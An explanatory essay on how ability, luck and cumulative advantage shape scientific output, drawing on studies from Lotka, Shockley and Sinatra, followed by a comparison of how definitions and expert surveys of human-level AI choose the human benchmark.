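Gibson and Light concluded that, above a threshold that varied with the discipline, a scientist's IQ seemed unrelated to success. The psychologist R. E. Rawles quotes the conclusion in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Psychologists call this idea the threshold hypothesis, and popular versions put the threshold at an IQ of about 120.

The studies of precocious children are strong evidence against the supposed threshold. The top 1% begins well above it, at an IQ of about 135, and the chances of a patent, a publication or a post at a leading university continue to rise from there. Lubinski and Benbow argue that researchers who found a threshold had used studies that couldn't have detected an effect above it. They say that a study of differences within the top 1% needs a test hard enough to separate the people in it, a large sample, achievements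 rare enough to distinguish them, and many years of follow-up. Rawles points out that Gibson and Light had a sample of 131 people, and their social scientists were just ten men from the economics faculty.

*Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) shows how a test can be too easy to distinguish among very able people. The study covered 714 students who were starting doctorates at leading US universities in 1992. By about age 50, 152 of them met its criteria for leaders in science or technology, mostly through a senior professorship, a long list of publications or large grants. The leaders' scores on the graduate entrance exam did not differ significantly from everyone else's. But the average mathematics score was 742 out of 800. About 30% of the men had full marks, whether or not they later became leaders, so the exam could not have shown which of those men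 was the ablest.

Critics of the threshold hypothesis also point to range restriction, which makes a relationship look weaker when everyone in the sample is similar. The Cambridge scientists' IQs had an SD of 6.3, compared with 15 for the population. If IQ and scientific success had a correlation of 0.5 among all adults, the expected correlation in a group with so narrow a spread would be only about 0.24. Random variation could easily hide a correlation that small in a sample of 131 people divided among several disciplines.

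Hiring can hide the effect of ability too. If a laboratory hires people on the sum of their reasoning ability and determination, an applicant with modest ability gets the job only if she is exceptionally determined, while a brilliant applicant can get it despite being rather lazy. Among the people hired, the less able will do about as well as the more able, even though ability helps all of them.

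These replies rebut the evidence for a threshold, but they don't show that ability is the main difference between scientists. A 12-year-old who scores 700 on the SAT has often had unusual teaching as well as unusual talent, and participants in the American study had access to accelerated courses, which Lubinski and Benbow themselves credit with improving people's later careers. Many of the outcomes, such as a single patent or paper, are also far short of outstanding work. The data support the view that the chance of success rises with ability at every level researchers have measured, but other factors may also matter a great deal.

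### How both findings can be true

Even if a person's chance of doing outstanding research rises steeply with ability, most outstanding researchers can have fairly ordinary scores, because far more people have such scores. Suppose someone of average ability has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming an outstanding researcher, and the chance triples with each SD. A person at +4 SDs then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the chance of an average person. The table starts with 10 million people of average ability, and the number at each higher level follows from the normal curve. Each number is then multiplied by the chance of success. For comparison, the table also shows the results if the chance rises tenfold with each SD.

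| SDs above average | People at this level | Outstanding researchers if the chance triples per SD | Outstanding researchers if the chance rises tenfold per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| +1 | 6,070,000 | 182 | 607 |
| +2 | 1,350,000 | 122 | 1,353 |
| +3 | 111,000 | 30 | 1,111 |
| +4 | 3,350 | 3 | 335 |

If the chance of becoming an outstanding researcher triples with each standard deviation of intelligence, outstanding researchers are most common near +1. People at +4 have a much better chance than people at +1, but there are so few of them that they produce only three outstanding researchers, compared with 182 at +1. If the chance rises tenfold with each standard deviation, the peak moves to a little above +2.

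The exact averages come from a short piece of algebra. The number of people at z SDs is proportional to e^(−z²/2). A chance that multiplies by a fixed amount with each SD is proportional to e^(bz), where b is the natural logarithm of that amount. Multiplying the two gives

e^(−z²/2) × e^(bz) = e^(b²/2) × e^(−(z − b)²/2)

The first factor on the right is a constant, and the second is the original normal curve shifted b SDs to the right. For a tripling, b is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1, so the average outstanding researcher is at +1.1 SDs, an IQ of 116, and only about one in 540 is above +4 SDs. For a tenfold rise, b is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3, so the average is at +2.3 SDs, an IQ of 135, and about one in 22 is above +4 SDs.

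The Finnish results fit a two- to threefold rise in the chance of becoming an inventor per SD of IQ, which would give inventors an average IQ of roughly 111 to 115. For the Cambridge scientists to average 126.5, the chance of becoming one would have to rise about sixfold per SD. Olympiad medallists have a larger advantage in winning Fields Medals than in publishing ordinary papers, so the chance probably rises even more steeply for the greatest work.

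The model is too simple in at least one way. It predicts that scientists' IQs vary as much as everyone else's, with an SD of 15, but at Cambridge the SD was only 6.3. Exams and degree requirements presumably keep out most people below about 110, whatever their other strengths. The model would also put about 5% of scientists above 150, whereas Gibson reported none. The small sample may explain part of that, and careers outside the university that attract very able people may also contribute.

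Even if outstanding researchers had an average IQ of 116, an IQ of 116 would not be enough to make someone an outstanding researcher. In the example, a person with that score has a one in 30,000 chance of becoming one, about three times an average person's chance.

### Choosing a problem and staying with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, discussed what else is needed in two essays from 2008. *Einstein's Superpowers* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that people confuse Einstein's fame with his potential. In Yudkowsky's view, geniuses are rare "but not all that rare", and most of them never do anything of great importance. He suspects this is usually because they fail to choose an important problem, find a new way into it, or persist for years with no solution in sight, rather than because they are less brilliant than Einstein. He does not claim that anyone could have done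 what Einstein did, and he says that Einstein was no ordinary man.

A reader replied beneath the essay that Einstein may have picked the right problem, seen the value of persisting and recovered from wrong turns because he was clever. If so, problem choice is a part of talent that IQ tests miss. But Einstein's later career suggests that a very able researcher can still choose badly. As another reader pointed out, he spent his last decades looking for a classical theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, which most leading physicists rightly considered a dead end. He was presumably still much more able than most of them.

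There is some statistical evidence that persistence matters. In McCabe and colleagues' study, the men who became leaders worked 56.5 hours a week in their mid-30s, compared with 49.4 for the other men. For women, the figures were 51.9 and 46.0. Long hours may partly result from success, since senior jobs demand them. But the women who became leaders had already spent about seven more hours a week on research and study in graduate school than the other women. The men showed no significant difference at that stage.

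*Above-Average AI Scientists*, the other essay, is about the people who were then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky had met many of them at conferences and found them surprisingly "ordinary". He placed them above the average scientist but below leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. He attributed this to self-selection, in which the strongest researchers understood how hard the problem was and chose to work on something else, leaving it to people who did not see the difficulty. He thought none of them was likely to succeed alone, but that they might succeed together by learning from one another's partial successes.

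Yudkowsky based his judgement on conversations and personal websites rather than tests, and he compared other people with a standard he had set himself. If he was right about the selection, it could reverse quickly once the problem began to look solvable. He acknowledged that a breakthrough could fill the field with people of Norvig's calibre. Seven years later, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman helped found OpenAI, whose stated goal was AGI. All three had competed in science olympiads, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

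## Why do a few researchers produce so much, and could many ordinary ones replace them?

Scientists differ far more in how much they publish than in how they score on tests. The Cambridge scientists' IQs ranged only from 110 to 141, yet in most fields a few people write ten or even a hundred times as many papers as the typical author. Talent could explain gaps this large, but so could small advantages that multiply, luck, and the rewards of early success. A handful of ordinary researchers can often match a leading one's total output, but matching the leader's best work seems to take many more.

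### How unequal research output is

Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, made the classic count. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, used a chemistry index, taking the authors whose surnames began with A or B, and a set of historical tables of physics. In both, the number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of contributions:

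authors with n papers = (authors with one paper) / n²

The best-fitting exponents were 1.89 for chemistry and 2.02 for physics. With an exponent of exactly 2, for every 10,000 authors who write one paper there are 2,500 who write two, 100 who write ten and one who writes a hundred. If nobody writes more than a hundred, 61% of authors write a single paper, while the 6% who write ten or more produce about 45% of all papers. Part of this gap reflects differences in career length, since many people who write a single paper are students who soon leave research.

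Citations, a rough measure of influence, are also distributed very unequally. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, analysed 26 million papers by 4 million authors and found that the most-cited 1% of scientists received 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. Over the same period the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of citations and 1 when one person has them all, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

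The best scientists probably did not become so much more able in 15 years. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) points to the growth of large teams over the same period. A laboratory head who puts her name on the work of twenty junior colleagues gets citations for all of it. In Aarhus University's article *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the study's researchers said that team size could play a role but that nobody had yet established the link.

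Results are also very uneven within one person's work. *Sandpile Universality in Social Inequality* examined winners of the Nobel and other international prizes and found that about 15% of a scientist's papers typically drew about 85% of their citations. Because the same person wrote both the famous papers and the neglected ones, differences in talent between people can't fully explain unequal success.

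### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, the Nobel laureate whom Terman's test for gifted children had missed, counted the papers and patents of researchers at Bell Laboratories and other institutions in 1957. Most had produced little and a few had produced a great deal. The counts followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a normal curve.

Shockley's explanation was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists the eight abilities he had in mind:

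- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with the changes the journal wants

If p₁ is a person's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on, then

rate of publishing ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

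Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight therefore publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as an average researcher, without needing to be extraordinary at any of them.

The formula also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the logarithm of output roughly follows a normal curve, as height does. This makes output itself roughly log-normal.

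Suppose that the eight abilities vary independently and that each standard deviation (SD) in any of them multiplies output by 1.5. Only about one researcher in 2.5 million would be at least one SD above average on all eight, and so publish at least 26 times as much as the median. But other combinations, such as being far ahead on three and average on the rest, can produce the same output, so about one researcher in 430 would publish that much. About one in 44 would publish at least ten times as much as the median. If people who are good at one of the eight tend to be good at the others, output would be even more unequal.

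In this model, a single serious weakness greatly reduces a researcher's output. A physicist might be 50% better than average at seven of the abilities but write so badly that she has only a fifth of the average chance of clearing that hurdle. She would publish 3.4 times as much as an average researcher, or 17 times as much if she found a co-author of average writing ability. Several readers of the blog post observed that an ordinary colleague can help a brilliant one a great deal.

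Shockley concluded that the best researchers in a laboratory produced about ten times as much as average ones but earned perhaps 50% to 100% more. At those rates, one of the best researchers on double pay produces as much as ten average researchers and costs as much as two, so a manager who wants the most papers for a fixed budget should hire the best.

Shockley later turned to eugenics, but his model doesn't require the eight abilities to be innate. People can learn to finish papers, accept criticism and resubmit rejected work. He also inferred the abilities from the shape of the distribution instead of measuring them separately, and he offered another possible explanation, in which the power of thought multiplies as a mind combines more ideas. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses his figures as evidence that people vary widely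 in performance. It adds that the gaps might come from learning, non-cognitive skills or several weakly related abilities, rather than from general cognitive ability.

### Luck and a stable personal factor

Shockley counted papers and patents, so his model doesn't explain why one of a scientist's papers becomes famous while the next is ignored. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied this in 2,887 physicists who had published steadily for at least 20 years. They scored each paper by the citations it received in its first ten years.

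A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper. The chemist John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists do produce their best-known paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but Sinatra and colleagues could explain this entirely by when people published most.

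They began with a model in which all papers drew their citations at random from the same distribution, whoever wrote them. In that world, the only difference between scientists would be how many papers they wrote. The model failed because the most successful papers came mainly from people whose other papers also did well. The researchers then gave each scientist a personal multiplier, Q:

c = Q × p

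Here c is the number of citations after ten years and p is the project's potential, drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. A project that would bring one citation to a scientist with a Q of 1 brings ten to a scientist with a Q of 10.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of log citations splits into a part from luck and a part from Q. Sinatra and colleagues estimated these at 0.93 and 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the variance between individual papers. An increase of one SD in luck multiplies a paper's citations by 2.6, compared with 1.6 for Q.

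Luck mostly averages out over a long career. In the average of 50 papers, the variance due to luck is only 0.93/50, or about 0.02, less than a tenth of the variance due to Q. So although the success of a particular paper depends largely on chance, a scientist's average success over many papers depends largely on something stable about her or her circumstances.

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same method to 28 creative fields, from pop music to zoology. They attributed a smaller share of the variation to luck, such as 52% in theoretical computer science and 56% in astronomy. One likely reason is that they used the records of 1.2 million scientists, who vary more than a few thousand established physicists do, so personal differences can explain more of the variation.

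Q does not necessarily measure talent. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as an ability but say that they don't know where it comes from, and that education, the institution and the size of the research community might all affect it. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would predict. An inborn gift could explain that stability, but so could a permanent job at a famous laboratory. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes a modified model in which a person's level rises for a time, which fits poorly with the idea that Q is fixed at birth.

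### When success breeds success

Large gaps can open even between people of equal ability if each success makes the next one easier. Price (1976) modeled this process mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* and showed that it can produce an inverse-square law like Lotka's. The sociologist Robert Merton had earlier named it the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew promising more to those who already have something.

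Suppose two equally able researchers have one paper each. Each time there is money for another paper, a funder picks one of them at random, with odds proportional to the number of papers each already has. After many rounds, every possible split of the papers is equally likely. In half of all pairs, one researcher ends up with at least three times as many papers as the other. An observer who saw only the final totals might well conclude that the leader was much more talented.

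Something similar happens with real grants. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant with others who narrowly missed it despite almost identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding.

Citations can lead to more citations in the same way. In one model, a scientist who writes a paper picks a few earlier papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. A paper that already has many citations appears in more reference lists, so other authors copy it more often. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues, in reply to Sinatra and colleagues, that an upgraded version of this model can also produce the pattern they attribute to Q. If so, some scientists could have long strings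 of highly cited papers without being more talented than others.

There is some evidence against the idea that fame alone draws citations. If it did, a physicist's papers should be cited more after her greatest success, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. However, the most successful physicists almost tripled their yearly number of papers over their careers, while the least successful increased theirs only modestly. Early success may bring money, students and time that help people write more papers without making each one better. Ability can still matter, because a slightly more able student is more likely to get the first grant, but the final gap in output then greatly exaggerates the original gap in ability.

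### Does performance follow a power law?

Psychologists who study work have argued about the shape of these distributions, partly because it affects how much an employer should pay for the best people. Under a power law, the share of people above a given level falls by the same factor every time the level doubles, so extreme values remain fairly common. Under a normal curve, the share falls by a larger factor with each doubling.

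In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis argued that individual performance follows a power law. They counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields over nine and a half years, and a power law fitted better than a normal curve in every field. If output in agriculture had followed a normal curve, about 35 of the 25,006 researchers would have had ten or more articles, but 460 did. They found similar results for most of their groups of entertainers, politicians and athletes.

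Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the skew often came from how performance was measured. They set out seven conditions for a fair test, including that a measure should reflect what people do, cover the full range of performers, and compare people in similar jobs over a fixed period. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and simulations, they found that a normal curve fitted better when the measure more closely met these conditions.

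The journal counts break one of the conditions because they leave out every researcher with no article in a leading journal. If skill follows a normal curve and only the best people enter the sample, the sample contains just the right-hand slope of the curve, which is very lopsided. Using totals rather than averages can also widen the gaps between people. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* discusses a baseball example in which the number of home runs depends on how often a player bats, and the gaps between players shrink when analysts use an average per attempt.

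But selection probably can't explain all of the agricultural result. The top end of a normal curve falls faster than an exponential curve, on which each extra article reduces the number of authors by the same proportion. Even an exponential curve with the sample's average of 1.9 articles would give only about 32 authors with ten or more. Something else must have produced most of the 460, such as large teams, unequal resources, skills whose effects multiply, or a search that counted several people with the same name as one author.

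O'Boyle and Aguinis had compared only two shapes. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, objected that their power-law conclusion didn't follow and considered the log-normal as another candidate. Five years after making the power-law claim, Aguinis tested seven shapes on 229 samples with Joo and Bradley in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). The results went against his earlier claim. In 75% of the samples, the most likely shape had an exponential tail, which is heavier than a normal curve's but much lighter than a pure power law's.

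Joo and colleagues suggest that an exponential tail appears when some people steadily add more output than others, and a log-normal curve when past output increases future output. But Shockley derived a log-normal curve from eight abilities without any such feedback. So we can't tell from the curve's shape whether the most productive people were born abler, learned more or had better opportunities.

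### Does science rest on average researchers?

Even if a few researchers produce most of the famous work, they may depend on everyone else. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. He thought scientific methods were so reliable, and specialities so narrow, that people could get useful results almost mechanically. Sociologists use the name "Ortega hypothesis" for the claim that scientific progress depends on many average researchers.

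In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether average researchers lay the groundwork for important discoveries. They reasoned that if so, the papers reporting those discoveries should cite average researchers' work. They found that physicists mostly cited a small number of eminent colleagues, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with far fewer scientists.

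Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They took the papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences and looked up how often the works those papers cited had themselves been cited. If the Ortega hypothesis is right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should draw equally on work of moderate impact. In all four areas, the highly cited papers drew more on earlier highly cited work than the moderately cited papers did. The researchers took this as support for the rival view that scientists advance by standing on the shoulders of giants.

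Both tests are reliable only if citations record what researchers actually used. A biologist may rely on a colleague's cell line, a technician's repair or another group's unpublished failure without citing any of them. When several papers would support the same point, researchers may also cite the one by the best-known scientist, so part of the apparent dependence on famous scientists could be the Matthew effect. The famous papers also drew on sources that may have been less famous.

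Cutting the number of scientists would also require knowing which ones to keep. Sinatra and colleagues can estimate a physicist's Q to within about 10% once the physicist has written 20 papers, so a funder could make a reasonable guess in mid-career. But students decide whether to stay in research during their training, before they would have written most of those papers. If there were fewer places, someone would have to choose among them much earlier.

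### Discoveries with several discoverers

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases, which he described in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). Two people had made the discovery independently in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in the remaining 17. Merton concluded that many discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, because if one researcher doesn't make them, another will.

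Merton still thought that geniuses mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists, several of them very eminent, to make them all. On this view, Kelvin was replaceable in each of these discoveries, but a genius does the work of many other scientists and does it sooner.

Price, who later developed the mathematics of cumulative advantage, offered a simple model of why discoveries coincide in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, then on average 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 80 have three or more. About three times as many apples have two hands on them as have exactly three, which is close to Merton's ratio of 179 to 51.

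The picture also shows a limit to replaceability. Of the 632 apples that somebody reaches, 368 are reached by only one person. Without that person, the apple would still be on the tree, at least until someone else came along. We can't use Merton's list to estimate how often this happens in science, because he collected only cases with more than one discoverer. The list also depends on how similar two results must be to count as the same discovery.

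### What happens when a star scientist dies

The timing of a leading scientist's unexpected death usually has little to do with the state of the field, so researchers can treat it almost as an experiment. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The stars had evidently supplied something, perhaps ideas, that their colleagues couldn't easily get elsewhere.

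In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected whole fields. Former collaborators published less in the star's area, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. The economists suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of the field while the leader was alive.

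These results make it hard to argue that a field needs its current star to progress. They are much weaker evidence about whether it ever needed that star, because the scientists had already published the work that made them eminent, and their successors could still use it. Measuring a star's lifetime contribution would require comparing the field with a version in which that person had never become a scientist.

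### The best idea or the total effort

Whether many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one depends on the kind of work. In a survey of thousands of star positions or a large clinical trial, every careful contribution adds to the total, so ten competent people can do more than one genius. When mathematicians try to prove a conjecture, one correct proof is enough, and a thousand failed attempts may add little. Many projects involve both kinds of work. A drug programme, for example, needs a good idea about the target before years of routine testing.

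The formula c = Q × p gives a rough estimate of how much this difference matters. The table compares high-Q physicists with median physicists, whose Q is about 2.5, assuming each writes 100 papers. The third column shows how many median physicists it takes to match the high-Q physicist's total citations. The last column shows how many it takes to have an even chance of producing one paper as highly cited as the high-Q physicist's typical best.

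| Q of the leading physicist | Rarity among established physicists | Median physicists needed to match total citations | Median physicists needed to match the best paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (+1 SD) | about 1 in 6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 6.3 (+2 SDs) | about 1 in 44 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 10 (+3 SDs) | about 1 in 740 | 4 | 140 |

Total citations rise in proportion to Q, so four median physicists with a Q of 2.5 together earn as many as one leader with a Q of 10. But one of the four can match the leader's best paper only by finding a project with four times the potential of the leader's luckiest one. The best of 100 projects is usually about 2.5 SDs above average in luck, and a project with four times its potential is another 1.4 SDs higher. A project that good turns up about once in 20,000 papers. Median physicists would have to write about 14,000 papers, or 140 careers of 100 papers each, to have an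 even chance of finding one.

For the same reason, a scientist with a low Q gains little by writing more papers. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that someone with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to receive about 30 citations, and that writing twice as many papers adds only seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should receive about 250 citations, and writing twice as many adds more than 50.

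The figure of 140 depends on the log-normal curve fitting the far tail, where there are few papers to check it against. Citations are also an imperfect measure of an idea's value. The "ordinary" researcher in the table is the median among physicists with careers of 20 years or more, who is already far from the median adult.

The table also leaves out the work of finding the best paper among 14,000. Mathematicians can check a proof, so a field of many ordinary mathematicians can pick out the one success fairly reliably. In subjects where a good idea looks much like a bad one for years, a large group without the third of Shockley's abilities, recognising a worthwhile result, might overlook its own best work.

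An AI system as good as a median researcher could run as thousands of copies, which would make up for its lack of brilliance in work where progress depends on total effort. If the copies all tended to think of the same ideas, they would help much less in work where progress depends on the best idea, because their attempts would not be independent.

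## Does "human-level" AI mean an ordinary person or a leading expert?

Definitions of human-level AI use different people as the benchmark, and some leave the benchmark unspecified. A "human-level" AI physicist might match the median physicist or the leading one, and it could take 140 median physicists to equal the leading physicist's best paper. Outside research, the term is even vaguer because it can also refer to an adult with no training in the task.

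### Whom the definitions pick

Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by percentile in *Levels of AGI* (2024). According to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. The labels apply separately to narrow systems and general ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, counts as a narrow virtuoso.

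This scale is demanding for specialised work because it compares AI with skilled adults. If one adult in 100 has a skill and everyone else does worse, the 50th percentile of skilled adults is the 99.5th percentile of all adults. A "competent" chess player, for example, would beat almost any adult. The two percentiles are almost the same for something nearly everyone can do, such as reading a short message, so an ordinary person counts as a "competent" reader.

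*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts psychologists' tests for machines and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%. The tests follow a theory that puts the general factor at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

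If a "well-educated adult" means someone with a university degree, the phrase describes a minority of Americans, 37% of those aged 25 and over, according to figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a broader group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. In the United States that would leave out only about 9% of adults, so the group's median member would be much closer to the ordinary adult.

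A definition also has to settle how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine areas and 10% in a tenth, such as long-term memory. Its ordinary average is 82%, which sounds close to human level. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and varies the exponent p in a more flexible kind of average:

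score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest areas. The system in the example scores 72% as p approaches 0 and 50% when p is −1.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition strictly, to mean that a system must match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. The systems that researchers tested in 2025 failed by that standard, and long-term memory was one of their most serious weaknesses.

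The research group AI Impacts uses another standard in its surveys of AI researchers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition doesn't specify which workers. For surgery, one respondent might picture a typical surgeon and another the best surgeon in the world. Even the lower standard is beyond any individual, because nobody is as good as a typical surgeon, translator and plumber all at once.

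### How much the wording moves a forecast

The combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the corresponding date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as evidence that framing strongly affects such surveys.

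Both questions compare machines with "human workers", so the gap doesn't come from choosing a different person. It is also hard to defend logically. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

Smaller changes in how the question is worded also affect forecasts. Adamczewski reports that some participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20 years away. Others gave probabilities for particular years, and their median was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

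AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The forecasts had moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The researchers said it was unclear why the two dates were still 56 years apart. They analysed 1,580 responses. They thought staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that the survey sampled from.

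Even specialists sometimes confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI Impacts' tasks question as being about a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a much lower standard than the AI Impacts question. The older survey's participants, who answered in about 2012, gave such a machine a 50% chance by 2040, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025).

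The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, defines the person more precisely. In its spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Yet a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which in a field like physics or chess is far above the 90th-percentile professional.

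The table lists these forecasts alongside one from participants in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median date and the definition they used.

| Who answered | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, about 2012 | Most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
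| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Contest forecasters, about 2025 | Every cognitive task better than humans | 2030 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Nearly all tasks in every non-physical occupation better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |

The typical human in the top row is the easiest standard to meet, but the earliest date goes with a much harder one because of who answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the contest's forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who already expected this level of AI by 2040. Each of these comparisons changes something other than the person the AI has to match, so we can't use them to work out how many years separate an ordinary standard from an expert one.

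The expert surveys may also be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. For example, experts in the institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

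AI can also match experts in one field before it matches ordinary people in every field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a milestone measured against the world's best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. AI could reach that milestone while still doing some everyday tasks worse than most adults.

### The argument that AI has already arrived

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published an essay by four academics from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. They think the fair comparison is with an individual person, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already pass it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

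1. General intelligence means performing well across many areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.
2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. No individual can do everything, everyone makes mistakes, and most people never make a great discovery. General intelligence therefore can't require universal mastery, perfection or great discoveries.
4. We judge whether other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
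5. Current models do more, in more areas, than we would ask of a person before calling that person generally intelligent.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages. This tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February, Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

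Models have since reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, where they have solved problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve. By the essay's logic, this doesn't affect whether they have general intelligence, because we never required people to make discoveries to qualify. But it does refute the objection that AI can only repeat what experts already know.

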